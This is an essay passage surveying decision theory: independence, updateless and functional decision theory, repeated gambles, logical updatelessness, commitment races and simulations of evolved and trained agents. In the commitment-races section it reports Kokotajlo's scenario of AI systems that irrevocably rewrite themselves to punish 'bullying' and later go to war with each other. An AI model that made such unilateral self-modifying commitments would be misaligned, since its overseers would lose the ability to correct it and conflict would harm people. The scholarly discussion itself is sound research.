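Thornley also objected to the post's use of rival theories. The post counts prospect theory and rank-dependent utility as evidence that independence is too demanding, but as far as he recalled, these theories were meant to describe how people choose, not how they should. He made an exception for Buchak, who defends a rank-dependent theory as a standard of rationality. Dai was more sympathetic, writing that UDT came partly from asking what happens without independence, and that as far as he knew, nobody had yet found a replacement for expected utility in handling uncertainty about mathematics. Another commenter doubted that UDT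 violates independence, since the agent still has a utility function when it chooses among policies. The commenter is right about UDT as Dai wrote it, but not about Garrabrant's version, which uses an arbitrary ranking.

One reader asked whether, in a free market of many smart AI agents, those that follow the axiom would gradually gain control of more resources. One reply suggested that the answer depends on how we measure success, because agents will do well on whichever measure they maximise. For example, agents that maximise expected resources will do well if we compare expected resources.

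None of this affects the post's point about Hammond's theorem, that an agent can drop separability and still have consistent plans. *There are no coherence theorems* notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't mention exploitation, so it can't fill the gap in the money-pump arguments.

### One decision and nothing to compare it with

Vladimir Nesov extends Garrabrant's argument. Axioms such as independence require an agent's choices in different situations to be consistent with one another. But a UDT agent that picks a policy makes only one decision, in one situation, so it has no other decision to be consistent with. We could ask what the agent would have done if most of its policies had become unavailable just before it chose. Nesov replies that this question describes an agent that updates on which policies remain, and this agent does not.

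A single choice can't show whether an agent maximises expected utility, because a utility function that gives every outcome the same value makes any lottery the agent picks one of the best available. If the couple's only decision is to toss the coin, they trivially count as expected-utility maximisers, although no utility function over the two cities would rank the toss strictly above both.

Garrabrant agreed with Nesov that coherence has no natural place in UDT, and said that this gave him no reason to expect rational agents to converge on having utilities. Nesov, however, thinks that any decision theory needs some principle of coherence, though it is unclear which. He wrote that "expected utility is no more a mistake than updatelessness". In his view, the expected-utility picture updates when it shouldn't, and the updateless picture has no concept of coherence.

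Nesov's caution seems right, because the single-decision argument also counts against axioms that Garrabrant keeps. An agent that will only ever make one choice needs only one policy, so it has no more reason to rank the remaining policies completely and transitively than to satisfy independence. Garrabrant's version of UDT keeps completeness and transitivity and drops only independence. His complaint about updating, unlike the fact that the agent chooses only once, is a reason to treat independence differently from the other two axioms.

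## When many gambles are settled by one commitment

An agent that rejects independence may still rank most gambles much as an expected-value maximiser would if it decides on many of them together. Armstrong (2009), in *Expected utility without the independence axiom*, keeps von Neumann and Morgenstern's other three axioms and replaces independence with two conditions. Both refer to the mean of a quantity the agent wants more of, such as money, and one also refers to a lottery's standard deviation, which measures how far its outcomes typically are from its mean.

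- Standard deviation bound: for every ε above zero there is a δ above zero such that the agent prefers any lottery with a positive mean μ and a standard deviation below δμ to a certain payoff of (1 − ε)μ.
- No love of risk: the agent never prefers a lottery with a positive mean μ to a certain payoff of μ.

Under the first condition, the agent treats a narrow enough lottery almost like a sure payment of its mean.

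Suppose the agent will be offered n independent gambles, each with mean β and a standard deviation below K. Their total has a mean of nβ. Its standard deviation is below K√n, because the variances (squared standard deviations) of independent gambles add up. The ratio of the total's standard deviation to its mean is therefore below K/(β√n), which shrinks as n grows. Once this ratio is below δ, the agent prefers accepting every gamble to receiving (1 − ε)nβ for certain. If it refused more than a fraction ε of them, the rest would have a total mean below (1 − ε)nβ, and an agent that doesn't love risk values a set of gambles at no more than its total mean. The agent must therefore accept nearly all of them. Armstrong extends the proof to gambles with different means.

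### Mean minus half the standard deviation

One agent that meets both conditions values any package at its mean minus half its standard deviation. If each gamble has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 10, it values n independent gambles at

V(n) = n − ½ × 10√n = n − 5√n

| Gambles | Mean of total | Standard deviation if independent | Value if independent | Value if perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
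| 1 | 1 | 10 | −4 | −4 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 | −400 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,500 | −40,000 |

The agent refuses a single gamble, is indifferent to 25 taken together, and values ten thousand at 95% of their mean. Its valuation approaches the mean only in relative terms, because the amount it deducts for risk keeps growing, from 5 for one gamble to 500 for ten thousand.

In the last column, all the gambles depend on one event, so they are won or lost together. Their standard deviations then add up as their means do, and the package is worth n − 5n = −4n. If each pair of gambles instead has correlation ρ, the value per gamble approaches 1 − 5√ρ as n grows. Even at a correlation of 0.04, this limit is zero, and the agent will refuse the gambles however many there are.

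### One computation, many choices

Armstrong's proof applies only if the agent chooses the package of gambles as a whole. Suppose the agent has seen the results of 9,999 gambles and is offered the last one. If it updates on those results, its past winnings are a fixed sum and the last gamble is worth −4 to it, so it refuses. Foreseeing this, it also refuses the gamble before, and so on back to the first, and it ends up with nothing.

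A contract covering all the gambles would solve this problem, but an agent that ranks policies by its prior doesn't need one. When it considers the last gamble, it still treats the other 9,999 as uncertain, and accepting one more raises the value of the policy by about 0.975. The convergence therefore depends on the agent still taking account of results it now knows did not occur.

The gambles can also be simultaneous, and different agents can face them. In *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, Wilkinson considers a choice between rescuing one person for certain and a 1/37 chance of rescuing 38. The universe probably contains a great many people who face similar choices and whose decisions correlate with ours. For an evidential agent, taking the risk is evidence that many of them take it too. If the agent cares equally about everyone and the benefits add up, it is in effect choosing for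 all of them, and the risky option looks better as their number grows.

Wilkinson concedes that for any finite number of choosers, some agents are cautious enough to prefer the certain rescue. But many cosmological theories imply that there are infinitely many choosers. In that case, he argues, the option with the higher mean is certain to turn out better, given a suitable way of comparing infinite totals. This holds even if some people tend to choose the opposite of what we do, as long as they are a minority.

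An FDT agent would count fewer choosers, because it includes only those whose choices depend on its own decision function. For exact copies, a single output of that function settles every choice without any outside binding, but this does not make the outcomes independent. If a thousand copies each bet on a separate coin, their gambles are independent, but if they all bet on the same election, they are taking one large gamble.

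Copies also share their mistakes. Suppose they all use the same method to estimate the mean gain at 1, with an error whose standard deviation is 2. The agent then has to deduct 1 per gamble for this error alone, however many gambles the copies accept, which cancels the whole expected gain. Wilkinson thinks his conclusion holds even with some dependence between outcomes, but for this agent it holds only if the dependence is weak.

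### Samuelson's colleague

The economist Paul Samuelson had already attacked a similar appeal to large numbers in 1963. In *Risk and Uncertainty*, he describes offering some colleagues at lunch a coin toss that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would accept a hundred such tosses. A hundred tosses have a mean gain of $5,000 and a more than 99% chance of making money.

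The colleague also claimed to be an expected-utility maximiser, and Samuelson proved that the two attitudes conflict. If someone would refuse a single toss at every level of wealth the sequence could bring her to, the sequence cannot have a higher expected utility than refusing every toss. The proof works backwards from the last toss. Whatever she has won or lost by then, she would be better off refusing it, so including it lowers the sequence's expected utility. The same is then true of the toss before it, and so on back to the first.

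For example, let her utility from gaining x dollars be u(x) = −2^(−x/100). Refusing the toss gives her a utility of −1. Accepting it gives her an expected utility of −½ × ¼ − ½ × 2 = −1.125. Accepting n tosses gives her −(1.125)ⁿ, which is about −130,000 for a hundred tosses. She satisfies independence, but adding tosses doesn't bring her any closer to ranking packages by their mean.

The agent that subtracts half the standard deviation makes the same choices as the colleague, because it values one toss at −$25 and a hundred at $4,250. Samuelson's theorem doesn't apply to this agent, because it does not maximise expected utility. The colleague's answer was therefore a mistake by his own standards, but another agent could consistently give the same answer if it rejected both independence and separability.

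Samuelson suggested that his colleague really wanted to divide the risk, by making a hundred tosses that would each win $2 or lose $1. The mean gain would still be $50, but the standard deviation would fall from $150 to $15. Insurance also works by dividing risk. A company that insures twice as many ships doubles its largest possible loss, and its owners are safer only if there are more of them to share it.

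Economists still disagree about how often the theorem applies. Samuelson warned in a footnote that it might not cover someone who would accept single tosses if she were richer. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, argues that expected-utility maximisers can accept long sequences of good bets that they would refuse singly, and that this is "quite usual". Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson’s Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, finds that people who become less averse to a given risk as they get richer will not do this. The wealth they need to accept N gambles rises with N, so anyone too poor to accept one gamble will also refuse many.

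Wilkinson's theorem in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* would make convergence much more common, but it is too broad. Under it, any expected-utility maximiser whose aversion to a given risk steadily rises or falls with wealth will rank options by their means if the options are repeated often enough. Someone with the utility function −2^(−x/100) − 4^(−x/100) is a counterexample. She becomes steadily less risk-averse as she gets richer, but she refuses Samuelson's toss at every level of wealth and so must refuse any number of such tosses.

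Convergence does occur in one of Wilkinson's examples. An agent can cure one person of blindness for certain or take a 1/100 chance of curing 101. If its utility is the square root of the number cured, it prefers the certain cure when it chooses once, but prefers the gamble if the choice is repeated more than 2,540 times. Here the safe option also adds to the total, so more repetitions lead to larger totals, and the agent is less averse to risk when totals are larger.

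### Too few gambles, or too large a gamble

The mean-minus-deviation agent would need about 250,000 repetitions before it preferred the gamble in that example, because the means differ by only 0.01 per choice. Repetition never makes the agent indifferent between two options with the same mean. It prefers a certain 1 to a coin toss for 2 or nothing, whether it faces the choice once or a million times.

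A single large gamble can also outweigh thousands of small ones. Suppose the agent already has the ten thousand gambles worth 9,500 and is offered another with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 10,000. Accepting would reduce the value of the package to about 5,975, so the agent refuses. Armstrong expects agents who satisfy his conditions to behave this way, buying health insurance but not insurance for household appliances.

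In a follow-up post, *In conclusion*, he accepts that his argument doesn't cover extreme gambles that an agent will face only once. For these gambles, he writes, "expected utility is just another choice, rather than a logical necessity", and he would himself penalise very large standard deviations.

These exceptions matter to a dispute about Buchak's risk-weighted theory. Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, argues that the theory offers no real alternative to expected utility theory, because both recommend nearly the same choices to agents who evaluate long courses of action. Wilkinson replies that the theories can still differ over rare decisions with very high stakes, such as whether a leader should start a war. He is right that agreement about everyday choices matters little if the theories disagree about the rare, high-stakes ones.

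Armstrong's condition against loving risk excludes agents that would still love risk however many gambles they combined. An agent that ranks packages by their best possible outcome satisfies the standard deviation bound, but it prefers a 1% chance of 50 to a certain 1 however often it makes the choice. An agent with a milder taste for risk would still value a large package close to its mean. If it added half the standard deviation to the mean, for example, it would value the ten thousand gambles at 10,500. Armstrong thought the condition could be weakened.

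### When stakes compound

So far each gamble has added to or subtracted from a total. If an agent stakes a share of its wealth each time, each win or loss multiplies its wealth instead. An agent with $1,000 might again face Samuelson's odds, where a fair coin wins twice the stake or loses it, and stake the same share of its wealth in each of a hundred rounds.

| Share staked | Mean final wealth | Final wealth after 50 wins and 50 losses |
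|---|---|---|
| 25% | $130 million | $361,000 |
| 50% | $4.9 trillion | $1,000 |
| 100% | $4.1 × 10²⁰ | $0 |

Staking everything gives the highest mean, but all of that mean comes from the one sequence in 2¹⁰⁰ in which the agent wins every toss. The agent is ruined in every other sequence. Repetition also doesn't narrow the spread of final wealth relative to its mean. Even with a 25% stake, the standard deviation is more than twice the mean after 16 rounds, so Armstrong's bound gives the agent no reason to rank these policies by their means.

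The logarithm of wealth does add up from round to round. If the agent stakes a share f, the average growth in its logarithm per round is

g(f) = ½ log(1 + 2f) + ½ log(1 − f)

This is highest when 2/(1 + 2f) = 1/(1 − f), which gives f = ¼. Choosing the stake this way is known as Kelly betting, after John Kelly, who published the idea in 1956. *On The Independence Axiom* derives it from ergodicity economics, but it also follows from applying Armstrong's two conditions to the logarithm of wealth instead of wealth itself. Over many rounds, an agent that satisfies them for the logarithm comes to favour policies with the highest average growth.

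In a long enough run, a Kelly bettor will almost certainly end up richer than someone who always stakes a different share. This alone doesn't show that Kelly betting is best. Samuelson considered the rule of always choosing the option more likely to leave one better off, and found that it can produce circular preferences. Following the rule also means taking a bet with a 51% chance of winning a million dollars and a 49% chance of losing a million, which few people would do. Someone who cares only about her expected wealth can stake everything each time without being inconsistent, though she will almost certainly be ruined.

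### The mean of which quantity?

Armstrong's argument leads to maximising the mean of whatever quantity it is applied to, but doesn't determine which quantity to use. After Peter de Blanc and Nick Hay raised this problem, he revised his post to clarify that the utility function has to be chosen in advance. Without the independence axiom, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem no longer supplies a utility function.

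An agent can therefore come close to maximising the mean of some quantity without having a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function. The mean-minus-deviation agent is an example, because it still violates independence when it comes within 5% of the mean over the ten thousand gambles. Samuelson's theorem covers agents that have such a utility function but don't come close to maximising the mean.

Suppose the agent is offered a free ticket with a 10% chance of that package and a 90% chance of nothing. It values the package at 9,500, so independence requires it to want the ticket. But the ticket has a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of about 3,017, so the agent values it at about −508 and turns it down. The agent would accept three such tickets with independent draws if it had to take all or none.

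## Where a single best policy is out of reach

An agent can rank complete policies by expected utility or any other rule only if it has a fixed prior, knows what each policy would lead to and has time to work all this out. In the problems where UDT does well, the agent has all three by assumption. A real agent starts with poor beliefs, has to act before it has finished thinking, and may face others who are trying to predict what it will do.

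### Different priors, different policies

Suppose two updateless agents want only money and face the counterfactual mugging, with its $100 payment on heads and $10,000 prize on tails. If h is an agent's prior probability of heads, it values a policy of paying at

(1 − h) × $10,000 − h × $100

This is positive if h is below 100/101, or about 99%. One agent started out thinking the coin was fair, so it values paying at $4,950. The other started out thinking it had a 99.5% chance of landing heads, so it values paying at −$49.50. Both now see the coin land heads. They agree about everything that has happened and want the same thing, but one pays and the other refuses. If they updated on the result, both would refuse.

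More evidence about the coin would lead these agents to agree only if the predictor also took it into account. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, describe a mugging for $10 with a prize of $100, in which the coin has an unknown bias and the agent first watches some practice tosses. If the predictor considers what the agent would do after the tosses it actually saw, the best policy is to pay unless those tosses raise the probability of heads above 10/11. If every bias is equally likely at the start, ten heads in a row are enough to make the agent refuse. If the predictor instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the best policy is to pay whatever the tosses show.

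An updateless agent can also keep handing over money for the sake of a branch it has long known to be unreal. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, a 2024 essay, Demski imagines a predictor who returns every week to ask for another $100 because of the same coin toss. Had the coin landed the other way, she would have given the agent $10,000 for each week she predicted it would pay. By the agent's prior, each payment is as good a deal as the first, so a UDT agent keeps paying forever. After two years it has paid $10,400. Demski suspects that many readers who would happily pay once would feel foolish by the hundredth week.

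A defender of UDT can reply that the agent is carrying out a policy with excellent odds, but those odds come from the prior, which may be bad. Demski's other example is an agent whose prior gives it a 50% chance of being in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards there reward agents whose policy is to refuse muggings on Earth. If the reward is more than $4,950, the agent's best policy is to refuse, and it will refuse on Earth even when it is certain it will never meet a lizard. If its prior had given Lizard World only a 1% chance, the reward would have to be more than $490,050. But an agent that has to learn what kind of world it lives in needs a prior that covers many strange worlds, and some of those worlds may have rewards that large.

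Demski concludes that UDT solves the counterfactual mugging only if the agent starts with the right prior. A real agent would have to learn that it was facing such a problem, and UDT doesn't guarantee that it will act on what it learns. He considers a rule under which the agent keeps using an old prior but eventually updates it on each observation. Such an agent would pay the weekly predictor for a while and then stop. It would be dynamically inconsistent, because at the start it would want to bind itself to keep paying. Demski doesn't claim that rationality requires this rule.

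### Mathematics the agent has not done

Even with a good prior, an agent may not have time to compare its policies. If it will receive ten yes-or-no observations and then make a single yes-or-no choice, it could receive 1,024 different series of observations and has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible policies, a number with 309 digits. Without predictors, the agent can ignore nearly all of these policies and choose the best act for the observations it actually receives, but it may not be able to do this when predictors are involved.

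This difficulty also weakens the claim that updateless agents are reflectively stable. Demski and colleagues prove that a UDT1.1 agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself if its payoffs depend only on how it behaves. They find the result unsatisfying because the agent settles its whole policy in one calculation, so it never has to trust a later choice it can't yet foresee. They also sketch a proof for UDT1, which works out each act when it is needed. That proof assumes the agent can judge the value of its later choice as accurately as if it already knew the choice. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

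Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the idealised agent with Alexei, a video-game player who can hold the whole game in his mind. He may not know which game he is playing, but he knows everything that follows from the rules of each. A real agent is also uncertain about mathematics. An agent is logically updateless if it ignores what it has learned by calculating, just as an agent following UDT ignores what it has learned by observing.

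Suppose the predictor replaces the coin with the trillionth digit of π, treating even as heads and odd as tails. For an agent that hasn't calculated the digit, paying is as good a policy as it was with a fair coin. If the agent then calculates that the digit is even, the branch with the prize is logically contradictory as well as unreal. A logically updateless agent still pays, because it uses the probabilities it had before the calculation.

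It is much less clear how far back the agent should go. If the predictor had used the product of 7 and 8, an agent that went back to before it learned to multiply might pay her too. An agent that is still computing has a prior that Demski and colleagues call "terrible". Early in logical induction, its beliefs can be almost anything, because it hasn't had time to make them coherent. But if it waits until its beliefs are good, it may already know the digit.

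Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on a logically updateless decision theory, argued in 2024 that this trade-off is fundamental. Learning the digit helps an agent in problems where it needs the answer, but stops it from coordinating with the version of itself that would have found a different answer. The same is true of every mathematical fact. Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information. On his view, it learns by responding to each fact as its past self would have wanted, so it can know the digit and still pay the predictor.

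Soto had considered the suggestion that an agent could learn everything and then decide what to use. The agent needs some rule for deciding. If the rule depends on the facts the agent has learned, the agent has updated on them after all. If not, the agent had to choose the rule before learning them. Yudkowsky's reply works for an agent that can foresee every problem it might face and write down when to use the digit. Soto's argument applies to agents that can't, including any agent that will later think of problems it hadn't considered.

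*Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* explains why it is harder for an agent to be updateless about mathematics than about a coin toss. An agent that is unsure only about the coin can hand control to a simple policy that it fully understands, but one that is unsure about mathematics has to hand control to a later self that knows more mathematics and whose choices it can't work out in advance.

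*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* proposes a compromise, in which the agent reasons for a short time and uses its early beliefs to choose a policy for how to use its later ones. This helps in a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent has more computing power than the predictor. If the agent simulates the predictor first, it learns what is in the opaque box and takes both boxes, which even a weak predictor can foresee. In the early stage, the agent doesn't yet know the prediction, so it can treat the prediction as depending on its choice, and it chooses to take one box. Someone still has to set the length of the early stage, and a length that works for one problem may be too long or too short for another.

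It is also unclear whether an agent should average utilities over mathematical possibilities at all. Dai called this use of expected utility a "temporary placeholder". *The entangled dimensions of decision theory*, the sequel to *On The Independence Axiom*, quotes his remark in full. In 2026 Dai still knew of no replacement.

The Dutch book argument, one of the usual arguments for probabilities, is harder to apply here. According to this argument, someone whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. The argument assumes that the bookmaker knows no more than the bettor. A bookmaker who has calculated the digit of π can take money from anyone who hasn't, but this doesn't show that the bettor is irrational. Logical induction therefore requires only that an agent's beliefs not be easy to exploit, where "easy" depends partly on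 how much computation the bookmaker needs.

Demski and colleagues think that logical induction needs several additions before an updateless agent can use it. For instance, an updateless policy has to specify what the agent will do for each set of beliefs it might come to hold, but a full description of the agent's beliefs at any stage is longer than any sentence the agent has assigned a probability to by then. They describe a construction by Sam Eisenstat that deals with this problem, and they conjecture, but have not proved, that a few further conditions would give a limited agent a stable version of UDT1.

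### Racing to commit

An updateless agent's policy may also depend on what it believes about other agents, who may be forming beliefs about it. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each must swerve or dare. Each pair of payoffs below lists the first driver's first.

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver dares |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | −½, −½ | −1, 0 |
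| First driver dares | 0, −1 | −10, −10 |

A driver who learns that the other driver is certain to dare does best to swerve, because losing 1 is better than losing 10. Each driver therefore wants to commit to daring, and have the other learn of it, before the other commits. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, points out that what matters is the order in which agents learn about each other, which may differ from the order in which they act. An agent can learn about another just by thinking about what the other would probably do, so it has a reason to commit before it has thought very much.

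Suppose each driver can either immediately commit to daring or wait and see what the other has done. If only one commits, the other swerves, and if both wait, both swerve. Let q be the probability that the other driver commits immediately.

Commit: −10q

Wait: −q − ½(1 − q) = −½ − ½q

Committing is better if q is below 1/19, or about 5.3%. If both drivers put q at 4%, each expects to lose 0.4 by committing and 0.52 by waiting. So both commit and both lose 10, the worst outcome in the game, even though each chose the policy with the highest expected utility by its own prior.

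If each driver had instead committed with probability 1/19, and both had known this, neither could have done better by changing its policy, and they would have crashed in only one game out of 361. But to estimate q accurately, a driver has to think about the other driver, and it may then conclude that the other has already committed. Soto notes that FDT does not prevent this. An FDT agent also chooses based on its current beliefs about how others will respond, and given those beliefs, committing without further thought may seem best.

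Kokotajlo mainly worries that advanced AI systems might make such commitments early and be unable to undo them. In his example, two systems each rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. Both define bullying as demanding more than a formula for dividing the gains would give, but they use different formulas. When they meet years later, each regards the other's demand as bullying, and they go to war.

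### Revising the prior

One proposed repair lets an agent change its prior when it thinks of something new. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, a 2023 post, Macé, Clifton and Kollin describe an agent, Alice, who plays chicken against a predictor. The predictor moves first but foresees how she will respond. With the payoffs above, her best policy is to dare no matter what she sees, since the predictor will then swerve. She has never considered that a predictor might be crazy and dare regardless, but she then sees this one dare.

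A closed-minded agent sticks to its policy and crashes. An open-minded agent works out what prior it should have had at the start if it had thought of crazy predictors, then follows the best policy under that prior. If c is the revised probability of a crazy predictor, daring is worth −10c and swerving when the predictor dares is worth −1, so an open-minded Alice swerves if c is above 1/10. She revises her prior only for the new possibility, whereas ordinary updating would also take into account that she saw the predictor dare.

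Alice's open-mindedness can leave her worse off. A normal predictor can dare in order to make her think of crazy predictors and swerve. She then gets −1, where a closed-minded agent would have got 0. She could refuse to revise her policy whenever revising it would leave her open to such tricks, but she would then crash into crazy predictors. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both avoid this kind of exploitation and follow the policy that is best by its revised prior. They prefer to accept the exploitation.

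They also leave open how the agent should set its revised prior, which is a hard problem even for agents that update normally. In *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, Sterkenburg and de Heide show that an earlier scheme for adding hypotheses during learning loses the usual guarantee that the agent's predictions will come to match those of the true hypothesis. They offer a version that keeps a form of the guarantee.

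LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, an entry that Demski edited in May 2026, uses the term more broadly for theories that allow some changes in probabilities without fully updating on the evidence. Demski argued in 2024 that we need such changes because we are unsure which prior we endorse. For example, if the designers of an AI system had narrowed the choice to two priors, they would want the system to find out which was right rather than average the two indefinitely.

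His 2025 proposal, *Geometric UDT*, applies this to values. Suppose a system's designers think people are equally likely to value rainbows or puppies, and the system will find out which soon after they switch it on. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Suppose also that people care as much about what the system would have done if their values had been different as about what it actually does.

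| Policy | If people value rainbows | If people value puppies | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| Make what people value | 100 | 90 | 95 |

A UDT agent makes rainbows even after it learns that people want puppies. Geometric UDT treats the choice of policy as a negotiation between the two hypotheses about what people want. It starts from the policy of an updating agent, which makes whatever it learns people want, and chooses the policy with the largest product of gains over that starting point under the two hypotheses. Here any change that is better under one hypothesis is worse under the other, so the agent keeps the starting policy and makes puppies when it learns that people want them.

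By the designers' prior, this lowers expected value by 5. The agent is still an expected-utility maximiser of a kind, because its policy is one of the best available if rainbows have a probability of 9/19 and puppies 10/19. But nobody holds those beliefs, since the weights come from the negotiation. One commenter thought the agent should simply make rainbows, because people in this example care about both worlds equally and rainbows are easier to make. Demski answered that this would be right if people wanted an even mixture of the two, but they want one or the other and don't know which.

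The proposal fails if the prior includes two exactly opposite hypotheses. Any change that is good under one is then bad under the other, so the product of gains can't rise above zero, and the agent has no reason to make even a change that every other hypothesis favours. Demski expects this to happen often with hypotheses produced by machine learning.

### Commitments that depend on the other side

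Agents can also avoid some crashes by making their commitments conditional. Yudkowsky describes how he would respond in a game where two people divide $10 and both get nothing if they disagree. If he thinks $5 is fair and the other player insists on $6, he would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player then gets less than $5 on average, so they would do better to accept an even split.

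In chicken, a driver who thinks that both should swerve could dare with a probability of just over 5% against someone committed to daring. The committed driver would then lose slightly more than ½ on average, which is worse than if both had swerved. But the first driver would lose about 1.45 on average, instead of the 1 it would lose by always swerving. The extra loss is worthwhile if this policy deters enough commitments, but wasted if the other driver committed without considering how anyone would respond. Dai has worked on commitment races on and off since 2009 and doesn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's reasoning into a general decision theory. He isn't sure that a good solution exists even in theory.

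If the players are programs that can read each other's code, they can set much more precise conditions. Suppose both drivers submit the program "swerve if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise dare". Both then swerve, and each loses ½. A driver who submitted anything else would face an opponent who dares, and would lose at least 1. Neither driver can gain by changing only its own program, so the two programs form a program equilibrium.

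Many other pairs of programs are in equilibrium. The best payoff a driver can guarantee itself is −1, by always swerving. Programs can therefore enforce any plan that gives both drivers at least −1 on average, by daring against anyone whose program doesn't follow it. Under one such plan, the first driver always dares and the second always swerves. Under another, they take turns according to a shared random number. Programs could even enforce a plan in which both drivers swerve in 19 games out of 20 and crash in the other, because each would lose only 0.975 on average. Program equilibrium rules out crashing every time, but it doesn't determine who will swerve or guarantee that nobody will crash.

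The drivers still have to choose between these equilibria, and they prefer different ones. If each submits a program that dares unless the other's program agrees to give way, they crash. Ordinarily, the order of moves would help settle the choice, because the second driver responds to what the first has already done. But an updateless second driver also considers how its policy affects a first driver who can predict it, so moving first no longer guarantees an advantage.

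Soto doesn't think greater intelligence will necessarily solve these problems, because the agents a superintelligence has to predict may be as complicated as it is. He is also unsure whether competition favours updateless agents. An agent that stakes everything on its prior may do very well if the prior is right and be ruined if it is wrong, so agents that keep learning might outlast it, much as Kelly bettors outlast those who stake everything on each bet. But agents that always respond to others' commitments may lose most of their resources to agents that exploit this. He thinks it is less than 50% likely that most superintelligences will converge on the same well-defined degree of updatelessness.

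## What simulated and trained agents do

Whether competition favours updateless agents is partly an empirical question. Researchers have begun to study it on a small scale by evolving populations of programs and by training single programs with rewards.

### FDT agents in an evolving population

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, ran FDT agents against rivals in three simulated games. The main one is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 1. The players are Cooperators, who always cooperate, Defectors, who always defect, and FDT agents, who work out what to do. The Defectors represent CDT agents, because CDT always defects in a one-off game like this.

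Before choosing, each agent receives a signal of its opponent's type. The signal is right 90% of the time and indicates each of the two wrong types 5% of the time. An FDT agent combines the signal with what it knows about how common each type is. It also assumes that another FDT agent with the same signal will make the same choice, which is how the model represents logical dependence. When the signal indicates an FDT opponent, the agent cooperates because it reasons that if it defected, most such opponents would defect too. On any other signal it defects, since the choices of Cooperators and Defectors don't depend on its own.

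| Average payoff | Against a Defector | Against a Cooperator | Against an FDT agent | Equal numbers of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defector | 4 | 10 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Cooperator | 1 | 7 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| FDT agent | 3.85 | 9.85 | 6.7 | 6.8 |

The FDT agent loses a little through its mistakes about the two simpler types of agent, but it gains more than it loses when it meets other FDT agents.

Topper then simulated 10,000 agents over hundreds of generations. In each generation, the agents played 100 rounds against random opponents. The program then copied 1% of the agents and removed 1%, with high earners more likely to be copied and low earners more likely to be removed. It also mutated 0.1% into a new type at random. FDT agents generally came to dominate, including in six runs with random payoffs. When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, cooperating offered them no benefit and they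 spread no faster than Defectors, but at about 65% they eventually won. They could also invade a population made up mostly of Defectors, but only with mutations, without which the ratio stayed at about nine Defectors to one FDT agent.

These results depend on a signal that nobody can fake. Suppose a mutant always defects but sends the same signals as an FDT agent. It would average 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 against FDT agents, who average 6.7 against each other, so it would spread. In a population of FDT agents and these mimics, the FDT agents would stop cooperating once mimics reached about 44%, and everyone would then defect.

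The causal agents in the model also cannot bind themselves. In the first generation, a Defector that could rewrite itself before the signals went out would gain 0.7 a game by becoming an FDT agent. Topper mentions a different flaw, that the FDT agents respond to the signal instead of to their overall beliefs. Even when the whole population consists of FDT agents and they all know it, they defect whenever the signal is wrong.

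Another of the games is Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The small box holds 1,000, and the large one holds 10,000 if a 99% accurate predictor expects the agent to take it alone on seeing it full. FDT agents average 9,910 a round and causal agents 1,100. FDT agents took over so quickly that it made no difference if the population started out entirely causal. Topper also tried six runs with random prizes and predictors of random accuracy, and FDT agents quickly took over in three of them. With prizes H and L and accuracy r, leaving the small box is the better policy only if

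H / L > r / (2r − 1)

and when this fails, FDT agents take both boxes as causal agents do.

An agent that used no decision theory and followed a fixed rule, leaving the small box when the large one is full and taking it otherwise, would have earned as much as the FDT agents. Selection favours policies by their average earnings over many rounds, which include branches that no single agent experiences together. It would therefore also favour paying in the counterfactual mugging, where a lineage that pays earns an average of $4,950 a game. The simulation supports the claim that policies FDT recommends can spread, but it is not evidence that agents need to reason about logical dependence to arrive at them.

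In the third game, agents guess a number from 0 to 100 and earn more the closer they come to two thirds of the average guess. With equal numbers of random, causal and FDT agents, the causal agents guess 23.68 and the FDT agents guess 21.05, which is exactly two thirds of the average. But Topper programmed the causal agents to leave other causal agents out of their calculations, and concedes that this may be too shallow. CDT does not require this omission, because a causal agent can predict what its copies will guess without believing that it influences them. If the causal agents took their copies into account, both types would guess 20 and neither would have an advantage.

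None of these games tests the independence axiom. Agents reproduce according to their total earnings. Every type either follows a fixed rule or calculates expected utility, and none has Allais preferences.

### What reinforcement learners settle on

A reinforcement learner tries acts, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour, without starting from a decision theory. Value-based learners keep a running estimate of the reward that follows each act, and usually take the act with the highest estimate while sometimes exploring others. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) works out what such learners do when rewards depend on their policy as well as on their acts. One example it gives is self-driving cars. If other drivers learn that a type of car is always careful, they may cut in front of it more often, and a trial of careful driving on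 randomly chosen days would not reveal this.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, a policy is a probability π of taking one box, and the predictor fills the opaque box with that same probability. One box pays 10 if it is full and nothing otherwise. Both boxes pay 15 if the opaque one is full and 5 otherwise. The average rewards are

One box: 10π

Both boxes: 10π + 5

Whole policy: π × 10π + (1 − π)(10π + 5) = 5 + 5π

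Always taking one box is the best policy, and it earns 10. But whatever policy the learner is following, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one. The learner therefore learns to take both boxes increasingly often, and its average reward falls towards 5.

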